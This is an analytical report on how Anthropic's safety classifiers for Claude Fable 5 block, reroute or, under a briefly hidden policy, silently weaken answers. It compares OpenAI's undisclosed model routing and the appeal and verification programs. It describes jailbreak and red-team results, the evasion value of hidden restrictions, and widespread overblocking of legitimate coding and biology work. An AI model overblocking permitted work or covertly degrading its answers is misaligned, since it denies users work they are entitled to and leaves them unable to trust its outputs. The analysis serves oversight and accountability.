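| July 1 | Fable 5 returns with a new cyber classifier | More flags on harmless coding and debugging, with no rate given |
| August 7 | Anthropic retrains the biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| September 1 | Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer cyber interventions per Claude Code session |
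| November | Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 |

The July update made things worse for developers to block a technique that, by Anthropic's account, wasn't dangerous. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its own small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic worked closely with the government on its response while the export controls were in force, but it doesn't say that the new classifier was a condition for lifting them.

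The release of Opus 5 on July 24 changed the consequences of false positives more than their frequency. By August, biology requests that Fable's detectors flagged went to Opus 5, which Anthropic describes as better than Opus 4.8 at scientific reasoning, among other things. Flagged cyber requests still went to Opus 4.8, so the engineer with the memory bug might get a better fix by choosing Opus 5 from the start than by asking Fable and being switched to Opus 4.8. Everyone could also use Opus 5 to search source code for vulnerabilities, and the same rule applied to Fable from September.

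#### The biology update

Anthropic has described its 85% reduction in two ways. In August, it said that biology-related fallbacks overall had fallen 85% across its products in testing. In September, it made a narrower claim in *Made with Fable 5.1*, saying that the safeguards fire 85% less often on "benign requests related to elementary biology and medical questions". Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported the figure more broadly, as 85% fewer interventions on medical or biology questions.

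The retrained August detector would cause about 15 biology fallbacks for every 100 that the launch detector caused on the same traffic. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research content. If it misses little of that content, at most about 15 of the original 100 fallbacks were on requests that the new rules are meant to block, so the launch detector's precision in biology was at most about 15% by those rules.

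Both versions of the claim can be true if nearly all of the original fallbacks were on elementary or medical questions. Otherwise, fallbacks on research biology would have had to fall just as steeply, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's check. So the launch detector mostly stopped people who were asking elementary or medical questions.

#### The September cyber update

*Made with Fable 5.1* also describes the 60% reduction for cybersecurity in two ways. Anthropic says in one place that its safeguards block "60% fewer false positives", and in another that Claude Code users can expect around 60% fewer interventions per session. It attributes part of the change to the new permission to look for vulnerabilities.

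Interventions can fall by 60% even if the detector's mistakes fall by less. Suppose that, out of 100 interventions on Fable 5, 40 were on vulnerability searches that the old rules meant to block, 40 were mistakes, and 20 were on requests that both the old and new rules forbid. If Fable 5.1 allows all of the searches and makes half as many mistakes, 40 interventions remain, which is a 60% drop even though mistakes fell by only 50%. Users benefit from both changes, but only the drop in mistakes shows that the detector has improved.

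Anthropic compares Fable 5.1 with "the previous safeguards on Fable 5", which by September included the stricter classifier from July. Some of the 60% reduction may therefore reverse the increase in false positives that the July update caused. It can't all be a reversal, because Anthropic also expects significantly fewer false positives than at the June launch, according to the Fable 5.1 system card.

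The card reports results for Anthropic's two samples of live traffic, both graded by a language model. In the sample on vulnerability finding, Fable 5.1 blocked fewer of the defensive searches (those of source code) than Fable 5. It also did slightly better than Opus 5 at launch, though Anthropic says the difference is likely within noise. Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model with lighter safeguards, failed to catch all of the forbidden searches of compiled programs.

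In the sample of purely defensive sessions, Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.

Fable 5.1 is about as permissive as Opus 5 on vulnerability searches, which Anthropic considers dual use, but stricter on secure coding and patching, which it considers benign. The extra caution seems to fall on the safer kind of work. This may be because Anthropic explicitly permitted source-code searches, while ordinary coding still has to register as clearly safe on a detector with a wide margin. The two samples come from different sources, so the comparison is only suggestive.

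#### The November update

The 55% reduction in Fable 5.2 comes from early testing on claude.ai, Claude Code and Cowork, another Anthropic product. Pogorelec gives the breakdown as about 60% fewer cyber blocks and about 40% fewer biology blocks. If *c* is the share of Fable 5.1's blocks that were for cybersecurity, and the other categories were negligible, then

$$0.60\,c + 0.40\,(1-c) = 0.55 \quad\Rightarrow\quad c = 0.75$$

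About three-quarters of the blocks were therefore for cybersecurity. The true share could easily be ten points higher or lower because all three percentages are rounded, but by the autumn Fable was probably blocking far more security and coding work than biology.

Two successive cuts of 60% would leave 16% of the cyber interventions that Fable 5 produced in August. A cut of 85% followed by one of 40% would leave 9% of the biology fallbacks at launch. These results are rough because the September cyber figure covers only Claude Code, while the November figures cover three products.

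These figures don't give a current rate, because Anthropic's only absolute figure for Fable is the share of sessions with any fallback, while the later figures count interventions. If sessions that used to have ten interventions now have four, interventions have fallen by 60% but the share of affected sessions hasn't changed. Someone who works on network security all day might notice fewer interruptions but still have some in every session.

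### The case for wide margins

Anthropic has never denied that it blocks legitimate work, but argues that the alternative was worse. It says Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant help with biology that is unavailable elsewhere, and that misuse could be catastrophic. Waiting for a precise classifier would have delayed the release for everyone by weeks or months, so Anthropic released the model with almost all of biology blocked. This policy mainly benefited people outside biology, while biologists and patients with lab results had legitimate requests blocked.

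In cybersecurity, the margin is also meant to limit the harm when the detector fails. An attacker who gets slightly past the detector reaches only requests that Anthropic was blocking out of caution, and has to get much further to reach anything dangerous. Anthropic says that all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June, including Amazon's, were of this minor kind. By that reasoning, the margin had worked as intended. Anthropic nevertheless trained a classifier to block Amazon's technique, and more harmless coding requests were blocked as a result. If a provider responds to every minor jailbreak this way, the margin will keep growing.

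The recall figures are strong. SC Media reported that Fable 5's safeguards blocked 100% of offensive cyber tasks in tests that didn't try to evade them. In a harder test, an automated attacker had 400 turns to complete a short offensive task and could rewind whenever the safeguards blocked it. The attacker succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% of the time against Opus 4.8. Most of the tasks were simple, and some amounted to encrypting files on a remote server. An outside partner sent Fable 5 harmful single-turn requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none of them. A bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours found no universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of request. The UK AI Security Institute, however, had made progress toward one in a short test.

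Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's classifiers "fully saturate" its test of recall on harmful cyber requests. The classifiers also fired consistently across all of Anthropic's cyber capability tests, so Fable 5.1 performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on those tasks.

The safeguards stopped nearly all the attacks that Anthropic and its partners tried, but these results don't show that the margin has to be as wide as it is. A detector that flags every harmful example in a test might still flag them all at a higher threshold, with fewer false positives. The 400-turn attack is more informative because the safeguards didn't score perfectly against it. But Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 differ in more than the width of the margin, so the drop from 56.6% to 5.4% can't be attributed to the margin alone.

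Later updates suggest that better training can reduce wrongful blocks without an obvious loss of protection. Fable 5.1 and 5.2 both block much less than their predecessors. Anthropic says it has found no critical jailbreak of Fable 5.1, and that Fable 5.2's safeguards are equally robust. These results don't prove that Anthropic could have had the narrower detector in June, since it spent the intervening months collecting examples and retraining.

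Results for the second-generation Constitutional Classifiers support the same conclusion, but less strongly than the headline numbers suggest. Red-teamers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to a first-generation system, or 0.019 per thousand. They found one in 198,000 queries to the new system, or 0.005 per thousand, while the published refusal figure fell from 0.38% to 0.05%. But one discovery is very little to base a rate on. The reasoning that gives an upper bound of 3/*n* for a test without errors gives a 95% upper bound of about 4.7/*n* after one, or 0.024 per thousand here. That is higher than the old rate, so the count alone doesn't establish that the new system is harder to break. Red-teamers also found no universal jailbreak in over 1,700 hours, which is additional evidence.

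Providers can also rely more on monitoring, which doesn't interrupt the user. The self-assessment method that Zhang and colleagues describe runs after Claude has replied, so a false positive rate of 1%, which would be intolerable in a system that blocks, only takes up some of a reviewer's time. They report that since June the method has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. Monitoring can lead to a ban or a better classifier, but it happens too late to stop an answer that helps somebody build a weapon, so it is a better substitute for blocking in the low-risk tiers than in the prohibited one.

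### Who is blocked

#### Developers and security teams

Developers began complaining within days of the launch. *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité* relays security researchers' reports that tasks as simple as analyzing code set off Fable's filters. These reports concern the detectors rather than the model's own refusals, but like Suiche's complaint about requests for secure code, they are anecdotes and don't show how common the problem was.

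During the same period, Endor Labs, a software security company, tested whether Fable 5 would write safe code by giving it 200 security-relevant coding tasks, and recorded no safety refusals. The company noted that this contradicted some of the community's reports.

The contradiction is smaller than it looks. With no errors in 200 independent cases, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.5%, which is enough to annoy many developers. The result also depends on how the test recorded a fallback. According to Anthropic, some Claude interfaces mark the switch to Opus only with a session event, so a test that looked only for refusals would have missed it. The test also covers the launch version, not the stricter July classifier.

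According to Anthropic's benchmark notes, its safeguards also intervened outside security, on some tasks in OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, and some in AutomationBench, which tests business workflows. A detector caused Fable 5 to score zero on those tasks. Anthropic doesn't say how many tasks were involved or whether it considers the interventions mistaken.

The clearest evidence that classifiers interrupt security teams responding to an attack is indirect. Anthropic lists incident response and containment among the benign tasks that Fable 5.1's classifier interrupts less often than its predecessor did, so the earlier classifier must have interrupted some of them. Anthropic measured the improvement for defensive work as a whole, with no separate rate for incident response. A separate rate would be useful because incident responders handle material that resembles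 an attack, such as malware and intrusion logs, and have little time to rephrase a request or appeal.

Improvements in the detector won't help penetration testers, because each new version has kept the rule against their work, although Anthropic's verification programs may.

#### Biologists

No profession has lost more access to Fable than biology, and the main evidence is Anthropic's description of its policy. Even after the August update, Fable falls back to Opus 5 on virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic says it "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks. Anthropic designed its detectors to impose these restrictions.

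Famulare's fallbacks after "Hello" are an exception. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* quotes his bug report, in which he blames the classifier that checks inputs. He wrote that no repository content, tool calls or file reads were in context. If he was right, his project files didn't cause the fallbacks, and the remaining explanations are memory, account instructions or a malfunction. Other users filed similar bug reports about harmless messages. These reports are anecdotal, but blocking a greeting is a mistake under any sensible reading of Anthropic's rules.

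#### AI safety researchers

There is no published block rate for AI safety researchers, and none of these reports is a well-documented case of one being blocked. Anthropic says that its classifiers for frontier AI development narrowly target work such as building pretraining pipelines and distributed training infrastructure or designing AI chips, and should not affect the vast majority of AI research. That statement describes the classifiers' intended scope, and some safety research falls within it. For example, a researcher who wants to know whether filtering a model's training data makes the model safer has to pretrain models, and the code for doing so looks the same whatever the purpose.

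Two of Fable's other detectors may also affect this group. The safety classifiers look for jailbreak attempts, which jailbreak researchers make on purpose. The distillation classifier might flag a researcher who trains a small model on Claude's answers to study it. Anthropic would probably consider it correct to flag the jailbreak attempts and a mistake to flag the researcher training a small model, but its published figures don't separate either case from the rest of the traffic.

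## Whether users are told: the hidden restriction in Claude Fable 5

When Fable's detectors flag a safety researcher's request as frontier AI development, another model now answers, and the researcher sees a notice about the switch. Under Anthropic's policy when it launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, Fable would itself have given a deliberately worse answer, with no sign to the researcher that this had happened.

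### From the launch to the apology

In its launch post, Anthropic said that Fable's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. Flagged requests would go to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic wrote that "Users will be informed whenever this occurs". The 319-page system card described a fourth area, requests "targeting frontier LLM development" (work on the most advanced large language models). Fable would give less effective help with these requests without falling back to another model, and Anthropic wrote that the safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Anthropic has since rewritten this passage, but *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), an essay written the day after the launch, reproduces the original.

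Nothing in the launch post was strictly false, because its promise of notice covered only the three areas it listed. But anyone who read only the post would have concluded that Fable's restrictions were always announced.

Anthropic said in the card that it added the restriction because it worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but the developers it least wanted to help were also the most willing to break those terms.

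Ready (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, objected the same day. Ready runs a small travel app and had trained a model for it that reorders search results. If Claude gave bad advice about such a model, Ready would not be able to tell whether Claude was confused, the problem had no solution or a hidden restriction had applied. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that a backlash began within hours. The critics included open-source researchers, former Anthropic employees and AI safety experts who usually side with the company.

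On June 10, Anthropic told reporters that it would make the restriction visible. A spokesperson apologized and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff." Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes a longer statement from the company's developer account, in which Anthropic promised that, starting that week, flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8 and users would see this every time. On June 11, Anthropic replaced the passage in the system card and recorded the change in a changelog. The changelog omits when the hidden version stopped running, how many answers Anthropic had weakened by then, and how the people who received them could find out.

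The reversal changed only whether users are told. Fable still restricts frontier development, and some critics objected to that too. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, complained that Anthropic was letting itself use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging anyone else who tried. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the category entirely. Others objected only to the secrecy. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic had legitimate reasons to keep others from using Fable for frontier development, but he called hiding the restriction "a serious mistake".

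### Which method Anthropic used

The original card said that Anthropic would limit Fable's effectiveness "through methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". This wording allows for other methods and doesn't specify whether Anthropic used one of the three, several, or different ones for different requests. The rewritten card describes only the fallback.

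People outside Anthropic therefore cannot confirm that the company steered Fable's answers. Steering had side effects on Phi-3 Mini and Claude 3 Sonnet, and these may or may not have occurred in Fable.

Anthropic expected the interventions to have "minimal behavioral impact" apart from making Fable less effective at developing frontier models. The passage cites no test of this expectation. It also refers to "detection methods" without specifying whether they read activations, text or both.

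### What 0.03% of traffic means

Anthropic estimated that the hidden restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, "concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations". The first figure sounds negligible, but the second implies that a few organizations could have been restricted heavily. If *c* is the fraction of the affected traffic that comes from those organizations, and *v* is their average volume relative to the average for all organizations, then

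$$\text{share of their traffic affected} \ge \frac{0.03\% \times c}{0.1\% \times v} = 0.3\,\frac{c}{v}$$

If all the affected traffic comes from these organizations and they send an average volume of requests, at least 30% of their requests would be affected. The share would be 60% if they made up only 0.05% of organizations.

The true share could well be much lower, because organizations that build AI models probably send far more requests than average. If they send ten times as many, the share falls to 3%, and at a hundred times, to 0.3%. Some of the affected traffic may also come from elsewhere, since "concentrated" allows for exceptions. Anthropic also doesn't define "traffic". If it measures tokens instead of requests, one long coding session counts as much as hundreds of short questions.

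Ready wrote that the safeguards affected 0.03% of developers, but Anthropic gave no figure for individual people. Its closest figure is the upper limit of 0.1% of organizations.

The estimate also combines correct and mistaken flags. If traffic is measured in requests, the average false positive rate could be at most about 0.03%, but the rate for people who work on machine learning could be much higher. If they send 1% of all legitimate requests, and half of the affected requests are theirs and were flagged by mistake, their false positive rate would be about 1.5%, or 50 times the maximum average rate. Anthropic made the estimate at launch, and it doesn't appear in the rewritten passage.

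### The case for hiding a restriction

Anthropic mainly argued that hiding the restriction would spare legitimate users. According to the statement Willison quotes, a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, and making it robust takes time. It argued that a provider can target an invisible safeguard more narrowly and release it quickly "with very few false positives".

A visible restriction therefore needs a safety margin like the one in cybersecurity. If nobody can see where the boundary is, the provider can use a smaller margin.

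Whether a narrow hidden restriction is better for users than a broader visible one depends on how much more harm a hidden error does. Suppose the hidden restriction wrongly affects 100 of every million legitimate requests, and the visible one wrongly affects 500. The hidden restriction does less total harm only if each hidden error does less than five times the harm of a visible one. A user who sees a fallback gets an answer from Opus 4.8 instead of Fable, and can take the problem to another company's model. A user who unknowingly gets a weakened answer may build on it for days. In machine learning, where a bad setting can waste an entire training run, a hidden error could easily do more than five times the harm. Anthropic published no false positive rate for either version, so outsiders can't replace these invented numbers with real ones.

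Secrecy can also make a safeguard harder to evade. An attacker who sees a block knows immediately that the attempt has failed and can use that to plan the next one. A slightly worse answer is much less informative, because the attacker first has to work out whether it is worse. This benefit is plausible, and *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* accepts it as probable while opposing the policy.

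The same essay raises the question of why Anthropic didn't also hide its restrictions on cybersecurity and biology, where misuse seems more dangerous. One possible reason is that a fallback answer can't be better than what Opus 4.8 can produce, while a weakened answer from Fable has no such known limit and might still contain the dangerous part. Anthropic hasn't given this explanation in its statements about the reversal, and instead describes hiding as a way to launch quickly.

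Commenters on the essay disagreed about how long the restriction would have stayed secret. One expected a well-resourced group in China to learn to recognize weakened answers within hours. Another doubted this, because such a group would never have seen Fable's full-strength answers on the same kind of work. Neither offered evidence. Small developers like Ready are probably the least able to recognize a weakened answer, because they have few other answers to compare it with.

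### The case against hiding a restriction

#### Errors that nobody can report

Users can't report a false positive they don't know about. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* says earlier complaints made Anthropic's classifiers more precise, and argues that secrecy would remove the information needed to improve them and much of the incentive to do so.

Anthropic could have found some errors without complaints from users. It keeps all Fable traffic for 30 days, partly to identify and reduce false positives, so it could have graded a random sample of the requests on which it weakened the model. But graders would often miss mistakes when the text doesn't show what the code is for. A researcher who saw a notice could have explained the code's purpose.

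After the reversal, one reader who commented on the essay was switched to Opus 4.8 while checking possibly incorrect mathematics in a published machine learning paper. The reader thought the model's work was high quality and would not have known about the switch without the notice. The restriction may have done little damage in this case, but the notice allowed even a satisfied user to recognize and report the mistaken switch.

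#### Bad answers with no clear cause

Ready's uncertainty about the cause of a bad answer can be put in numbers. Let *r* be the share of a user's requests that the provider weakens, *w* the chance that a weakened answer is bad, and *u* the chance that an ordinary one is. The chance that a given bad answer is the result of the restriction is

$$P(\text{weakened} \mid \text{bad}) = \frac{r\,w}{r\,w + (1-r)\,u}$$

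Suppose that 10% of ordinary answers and 60% of weakened ones are bad. If a user's requests are weakened at the average rate of 0.03%, only about 0.2% of the bad answers they get are weakened ones. If the user works in an organization where 30% of requests are weakened, the share is 72%. The first user can safely ignore the restriction as an explanation for a bad answer and the second should suspect it first, but when the restriction is hidden, neither knows which situation they are in.

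Sayash Kapoor, who studies how AI systems are evaluated, raised the same problem for evaluators, who couldn't tell a model's own failures from the effects of the provider's restriction. For example, if Fable could solve 70% of the tasks in a benchmark on training infrastructure at full effort and 40% when weakened, it would score 55% if the restriction applied to half of the tasks. The evaluator couldn't distinguish it from a model that scores 55% at full effort. With a visible fallback, the evaluator could separate the flagged tasks from the rest and report a score for each group.

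Visible blocks also let outsiders measure the classifier's false positives. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* describes a test that gave Fable 5 harmless academic questions from MMLU and counted how many the classifier refused, with Opus 4.8 as the control. If the classifier had weakened the answers instead, the test would have found no refusals. At most, it would have shown lower accuracy, but not how much of the loss came from the restriction.

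#### A boundary that can move

A provider can also broaden a hidden restriction without anyone outside noticing. Users might see that the model had got worse at some task, but they would have no reason to link this to a change in policy.

Anthropic's description of the category has changed since June. The rewritten card kept the original examples of pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure and chip design. Anthropic's current help page leaves out pretraining pipelines and adds "kernel development for certain non-standard chips". A kernel is a small program that runs directly on a chip. Both lists give only examples, so the difference doesn't prove that the boundary moved. If it did, programmers who write kernels can now notice the fallbacks and complain. Under the original policy, their code would only have become slower or less reliable.

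This argument is about what a provider could do. There is no evidence that Anthropic secretly broadened the restriction in the short time it was hidden. Making a restriction visible also makes it easier to detect when a provider broadens it, but doesn't prevent the provider from doing so.

#### Users who stay away

The restriction also harmed people whose requests Anthropic might never have weakened. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reports that almost none of the author's friends in safety research could tell whether their work would trigger the restriction, and that they were extremely hesitant to use Fable as a result. This is a small, self-selected group, questioned within a day of the launch. But once a provider announces that it sometimes secretly weakens answers, anyone whose work is close to what it restricts has a reason to distrust every answer, no matter how often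 the restriction applies. A false positive rate can't include the requests these people decide not to send.

An entirely secret policy would not have had this effect until somebody discovered it. Anthropic at least disclosed that hidden restrictions existed. Willison (2026), in a post also titled *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, believed this was the first time the company had announced anything of the kind.

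On balance, the arguments favor telling users, at least for this category. The benefit Anthropic claimed for legitimate users depends on an unpublished error rate, whereas secrecy directly damages error reports and evaluations. The argument about evasion is stronger, and it might outweigh the rest in a category where one successful attack could kill many people. But Anthropic said it was uncertain how severe the risks of faster AI development are, and it chose visible restrictions for the two categories in which it feared mass casualties.

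### Did visibility raise the number of false positives?

Anthropic warned in its apology that users might see more false positives as it refined the classifiers. This follows from its argument for hiding the restriction, since a visible restriction needs a wider margin. Anthropic also had to make the change within days, so it had little time to gather harmless examples near the new boundary.

No published figure shows whether the increase occurred. Anthropic gave no false positive rate for the hidden version, and there is no later estimate to compare with the 0.03% one. Users' early experience was also brief, because Anthropic suspended Fable on June 12, the same week it began introducing the visible fallback. The model returned in July with a stricter cyber classifier, so if users noticed more fallbacks overall after that, it would be weak evidence about frontier development.

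Anthropic's billing rules provide further evidence. Normally a customer doesn't pay for a request that a classifier refuses before Fable produces any output. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* makes an exception for biology, frontier development and attempts to extract the model's reasoning, on the grounds that these are the categories with "low volumes of false positives, as of September 2026". The help page instead describes them as the categories with the lowest false positive *rates*.

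A low volume of false positives doesn't imply a low rate. If few people ask about training infrastructure, the detector could wrongly flag a large share of their requests and still produce few false positives overall. Biology's place on the list is another reason for caution, because Anthropic doesn't count its deliberate blocks on professional biology research as false positives.

The billing rules are still some evidence that the visible classifier doesn't stop large numbers of people by mistake, since if it did, charging for wrongful refusals would annoy many customers. But the rules don't establish whether it makes more mistakes than the hidden version did. Anthropic published a before-and-after comparison for biology, showing an 85% drop in fallbacks, but none for frontier development. Its system card for Fable 5.1 has sections on how well the cyber safeguards work but none on the frontier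 development classifier.

Customers also pay for requests that are wrongly refused. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, such a request with 100,000 tokens of code would cost $1 before any discount for stored input. If another model then answers, the customer pays for that answer too. Anthropic charges for these refusals to make large-scale attacks on its safeguards more expensive, but legitimate users pay the same charge.

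### The notices that replaced the hidden restriction

The form of notice depends on how a person reaches Fable.

| Where the request comes from | What shows the restriction | What is easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's web, desktop and mobile apps | A message about the switch, and a label naming the model that answered | The trigger may be in a file or search result the user never read |
| API, with no fallback set up | A refusal with the category "frontier_llm" and a short explanation | The refusal counts technically as a successful response, so software that looks for errors won't report it |
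| API, with automatic fallback | The name of the model that answered, and a marker where one model took over from another | Later turns can go straight to the fallback model without a new marker |
| Some other Claude interfaces | An event in the session record | Someone who reads only the answer won't see it |

In the apps, users can also turn automatic switching off. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the message or choose a weaker model. This is the clearest form of notice, because the user gets no answer until they do one or the other.

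The API gives more detail, with a refusal category that distinguishes frontier development from cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation that "Benign machine learning work can also trigger this category". But some refusals have no category, which Anthropic describes as permanent and normal. For the apps, Anthropic describes a message explaining that the model switched, but doesn't say whether the message names a category.

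After a fallback, the API can store for about an hour which model served the conversation and send later requests directly to it. Anthropic does this to avoid attempts that would probably fail again. No model has declined these later turns, so they carry no marker of a switch. The response still names the model that answered, and its usage record shows the fallback. A developer who counts only the markers will underestimate how many answers came from the weaker model.

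None of these notices identifies the words that triggered the detector, gives its score or shows how close the request came to passing. The explanation in the API's example, that the request "could enable cyber harm", only restates the category. A researcher whose experiment triggers the frontier development classifier learns which rule applied but not what in a long project looked like a violation. More detail would help correct mistakes, but it would also help people evade the detector. The provider could give these details to a reviewer instead of including them in every notice.

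Even when the developer is told about a restriction, the end user may not be. When a company builds a coding assistant on the API, Anthropic sends the refusal category to the company's software. Unless the company passes it on, its customers see only an answer from a weaker model, and a customer with faulty code is in the same position as under the hidden policy.

Finally, users who see no notice can't be sure that no restriction occurred. Anthropic has promised to show them every fallback in this category, but they can't check from their own conversations whether the same model also received a modified prompt or a steering vector.

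### How OpenAI's users learned about rerouting

OpenAI has also sent flagged requests to other models without clearly telling users at the time. On September 2, 2025, it announced a system to route ChatGPT conversations showing "acute distress" to models better suited to them. On September 27, users reported that ChatGPT was sending messages to an undocumented model called gpt-5-chat-safety. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* traces the discovery to telemetry, the technical data that accompanies a conversation.

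Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded the next day. His statement, which Willison (2025) reproduces, described a test of routing for "sensitive and emotional topics" that switched models one message at a time. He said ChatGPT would tell users which model was active "when asked". The Decoder pointed out that these topics were a broader category than acute distress, the category OpenAI had announced earlier in the month.

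Telling users about a switch only when they ask is weak notice, because they have to suspect a switch before asking. Since the routing worked message by message, an answer about the current model might not apply to the previous reply. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported that users couldn't turn the routing off and that it wasn't particularly clear when a switch happened. OpenAI later described a "Used GPT-5" note that sometimes appears under a rerouted reply, according to a passage quoted in *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)* (2025), a thread on the company's forum.

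A similar sequence followed in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, when the company began rerouting suspected cybersecurity work from GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2. On February 12, 2026, a paying user noticed that Codex had suddenly become slower and felt different. The user turned on detailed logging and found that GPT-5.2 was answering, according to *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026). OpenAI planned to add notices to all its Codex products, according to a message quoted in another forum thread, *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*. It also directed affected users to a verification program. On the API, suspicious activity above a threshold could instead lead to a "cyber_policy" error and a temporary loss of access to the model.

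By April, OpenAI had added notices of rerouting. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a message in the product and a field in the response logs that names the model that answered. It also cites dozens of reports of legitimate development work that set off the classifier. These complaints can't establish a false positive rate, but users could make them only because they knew about the rerouting. After repeated flags, OpenAI can reroute every request from an account until the user gains verified access or the measure expires. A few false positives about security code can then also weaken the answers to a user's unrelated questions.

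OpenAI's users discovered both systems because a different model was answering, and its name appeared in technical data that some of them knew how to read. Under Anthropic's original plan for Fable, the same model would have answered under the same name. Without the paragraph in the system card, users could have noticed the restriction only through the quality of the answers.

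## How users can contest a restriction

A user who thinks a restriction was wrong can ask the provider to correct that one decision, apply for a standing exemption or, if the provider has closed the account, appeal the suspension. The right choice depends on whether the detector made a mistake or worked as the provider intended. The engineer fixing a known flaw can report a mistake. The penetration tester with a signed contract needs an exemption, because Anthropic means to block that work on Fable.

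| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong block | Feedback button; an escalation form for approved security users | Feedback command in Codex | General feedback buttons in Gemini |
| Standing exemption | Verification programs for cybersecurity and life sciences | Trusted access for cybersecurity; special access for life science institutions | Some filters that developers can adjust themselves |
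| Suspended account | Appeal form | Appeal to the support team | Appeal form |

### Correcting one wrong block

Most Claude users can dispute a single block only through the feedback button, with no promise of a ruling. Users whom Anthropic has approved for security work can also request a review. In *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email that its recipient posted online, Anthropic asks approved users who still run into blocks to check that they are signed in to the right organization and that their work isn't prohibited. They can then submit a form, and Anthropic promises that its team "will review the specific block". The email gives no deadline for the review and doesn't promise an explanation or a reversal.

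Anthropic tells developers that they don't need verification for everyday work such as patching known issues. But a developer who takes that advice and is wrongly blocked isn't promised an individual review, even though someone vetted for riskier work is.

OpenAI lets Codex users report a mistaken reroute with a feedback command, but it doesn't promise a decision on each report. Google's researchers don't say what happens to requests that Gemini's cyber probe flags, so a Gemini user may not know there is a decision to dispute.

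### What Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program offers

A standing exemption is more useful to people whose work keeps setting off a detector. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers of access, which replaced a single tier in October 2026.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Individuals and organizations on any paid plan | Two days |
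| Red Team Access | Authorized penetration tests, exploit development | Organizations on Enterprise or the API, for up to 75 people | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organizations on Enterprise or the API, for up to 25 people | None |

Anthropic decides on applications, and it reviews those for Specialized Access jointly with the US government. The tiers cover Claude Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models but not Fable, so approval doesn't loosen Fable's detector. An approved user can avoid the detector by switching to Mythos, which has the same weights and looser safeguards.

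The exemption applies only to cybersecurity. The biology safeguards stay in place in every tier, and the program does not help safety researchers whose work triggers the frontier development classifier. Some activities, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks, remain forbidden to everyone. Anthropic also warns that approved users may still see blocks on work their tier allows.

#### Identity and security checks

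Individual applicants need a physical government photo ID and a phone, because they may have to take a live selfie. Organizations must also give their legal name, address and registration number. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the contractor Persona collects and holds the ID and selfie. Anthropic can view the records through Persona's platform, for example when it reviews an appeal, but doesn't copy the images. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* notes that the help page gives no specific retention period.

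Organizations also have to vouch for their own security. Defense Access currently requires multi-factor authentication and replacing API keys at least every seven days. From December 15, Anthropic will require phishing-resistant authentication and stop accepting long-lived keys. Red Team Access also requires background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outbound network traffic.

#### Data retention

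Anthropic has gradually relaxed its terms on data retention. The application form in its *Cyber Use Case* excluded organizations with zero data retention, meaning that the provider doesn't store their requests and answers. Later, *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* allowed these customers to join the program if they set up a separate workspace with retention turned on. Under the current terms, an organization that already has a retention exemption for Fable or Mythos can keep it for its internal work in the program, but everyone else must accept retention.

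Joining changes little for someone who already uses Fable without an exemption, since Anthropic has required 30 days of retention for Fable and Mythos traffic since June. It mainly burdens firms that use Opus or Sonnet with zero retention. They may have promised their own clients that no outside company would store the clients' code. Anthropic plans to let eligible organizations keep the data in cloud storage they control.

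Anthropic may keep data beyond the 30-day limit if its automated trust and safety systems have flagged the data or the law requires it. If a detector's block counts as such a flag, Anthropic could keep a wrongly blocked request longer than an ordinary one.

#### Refusals and waiting times

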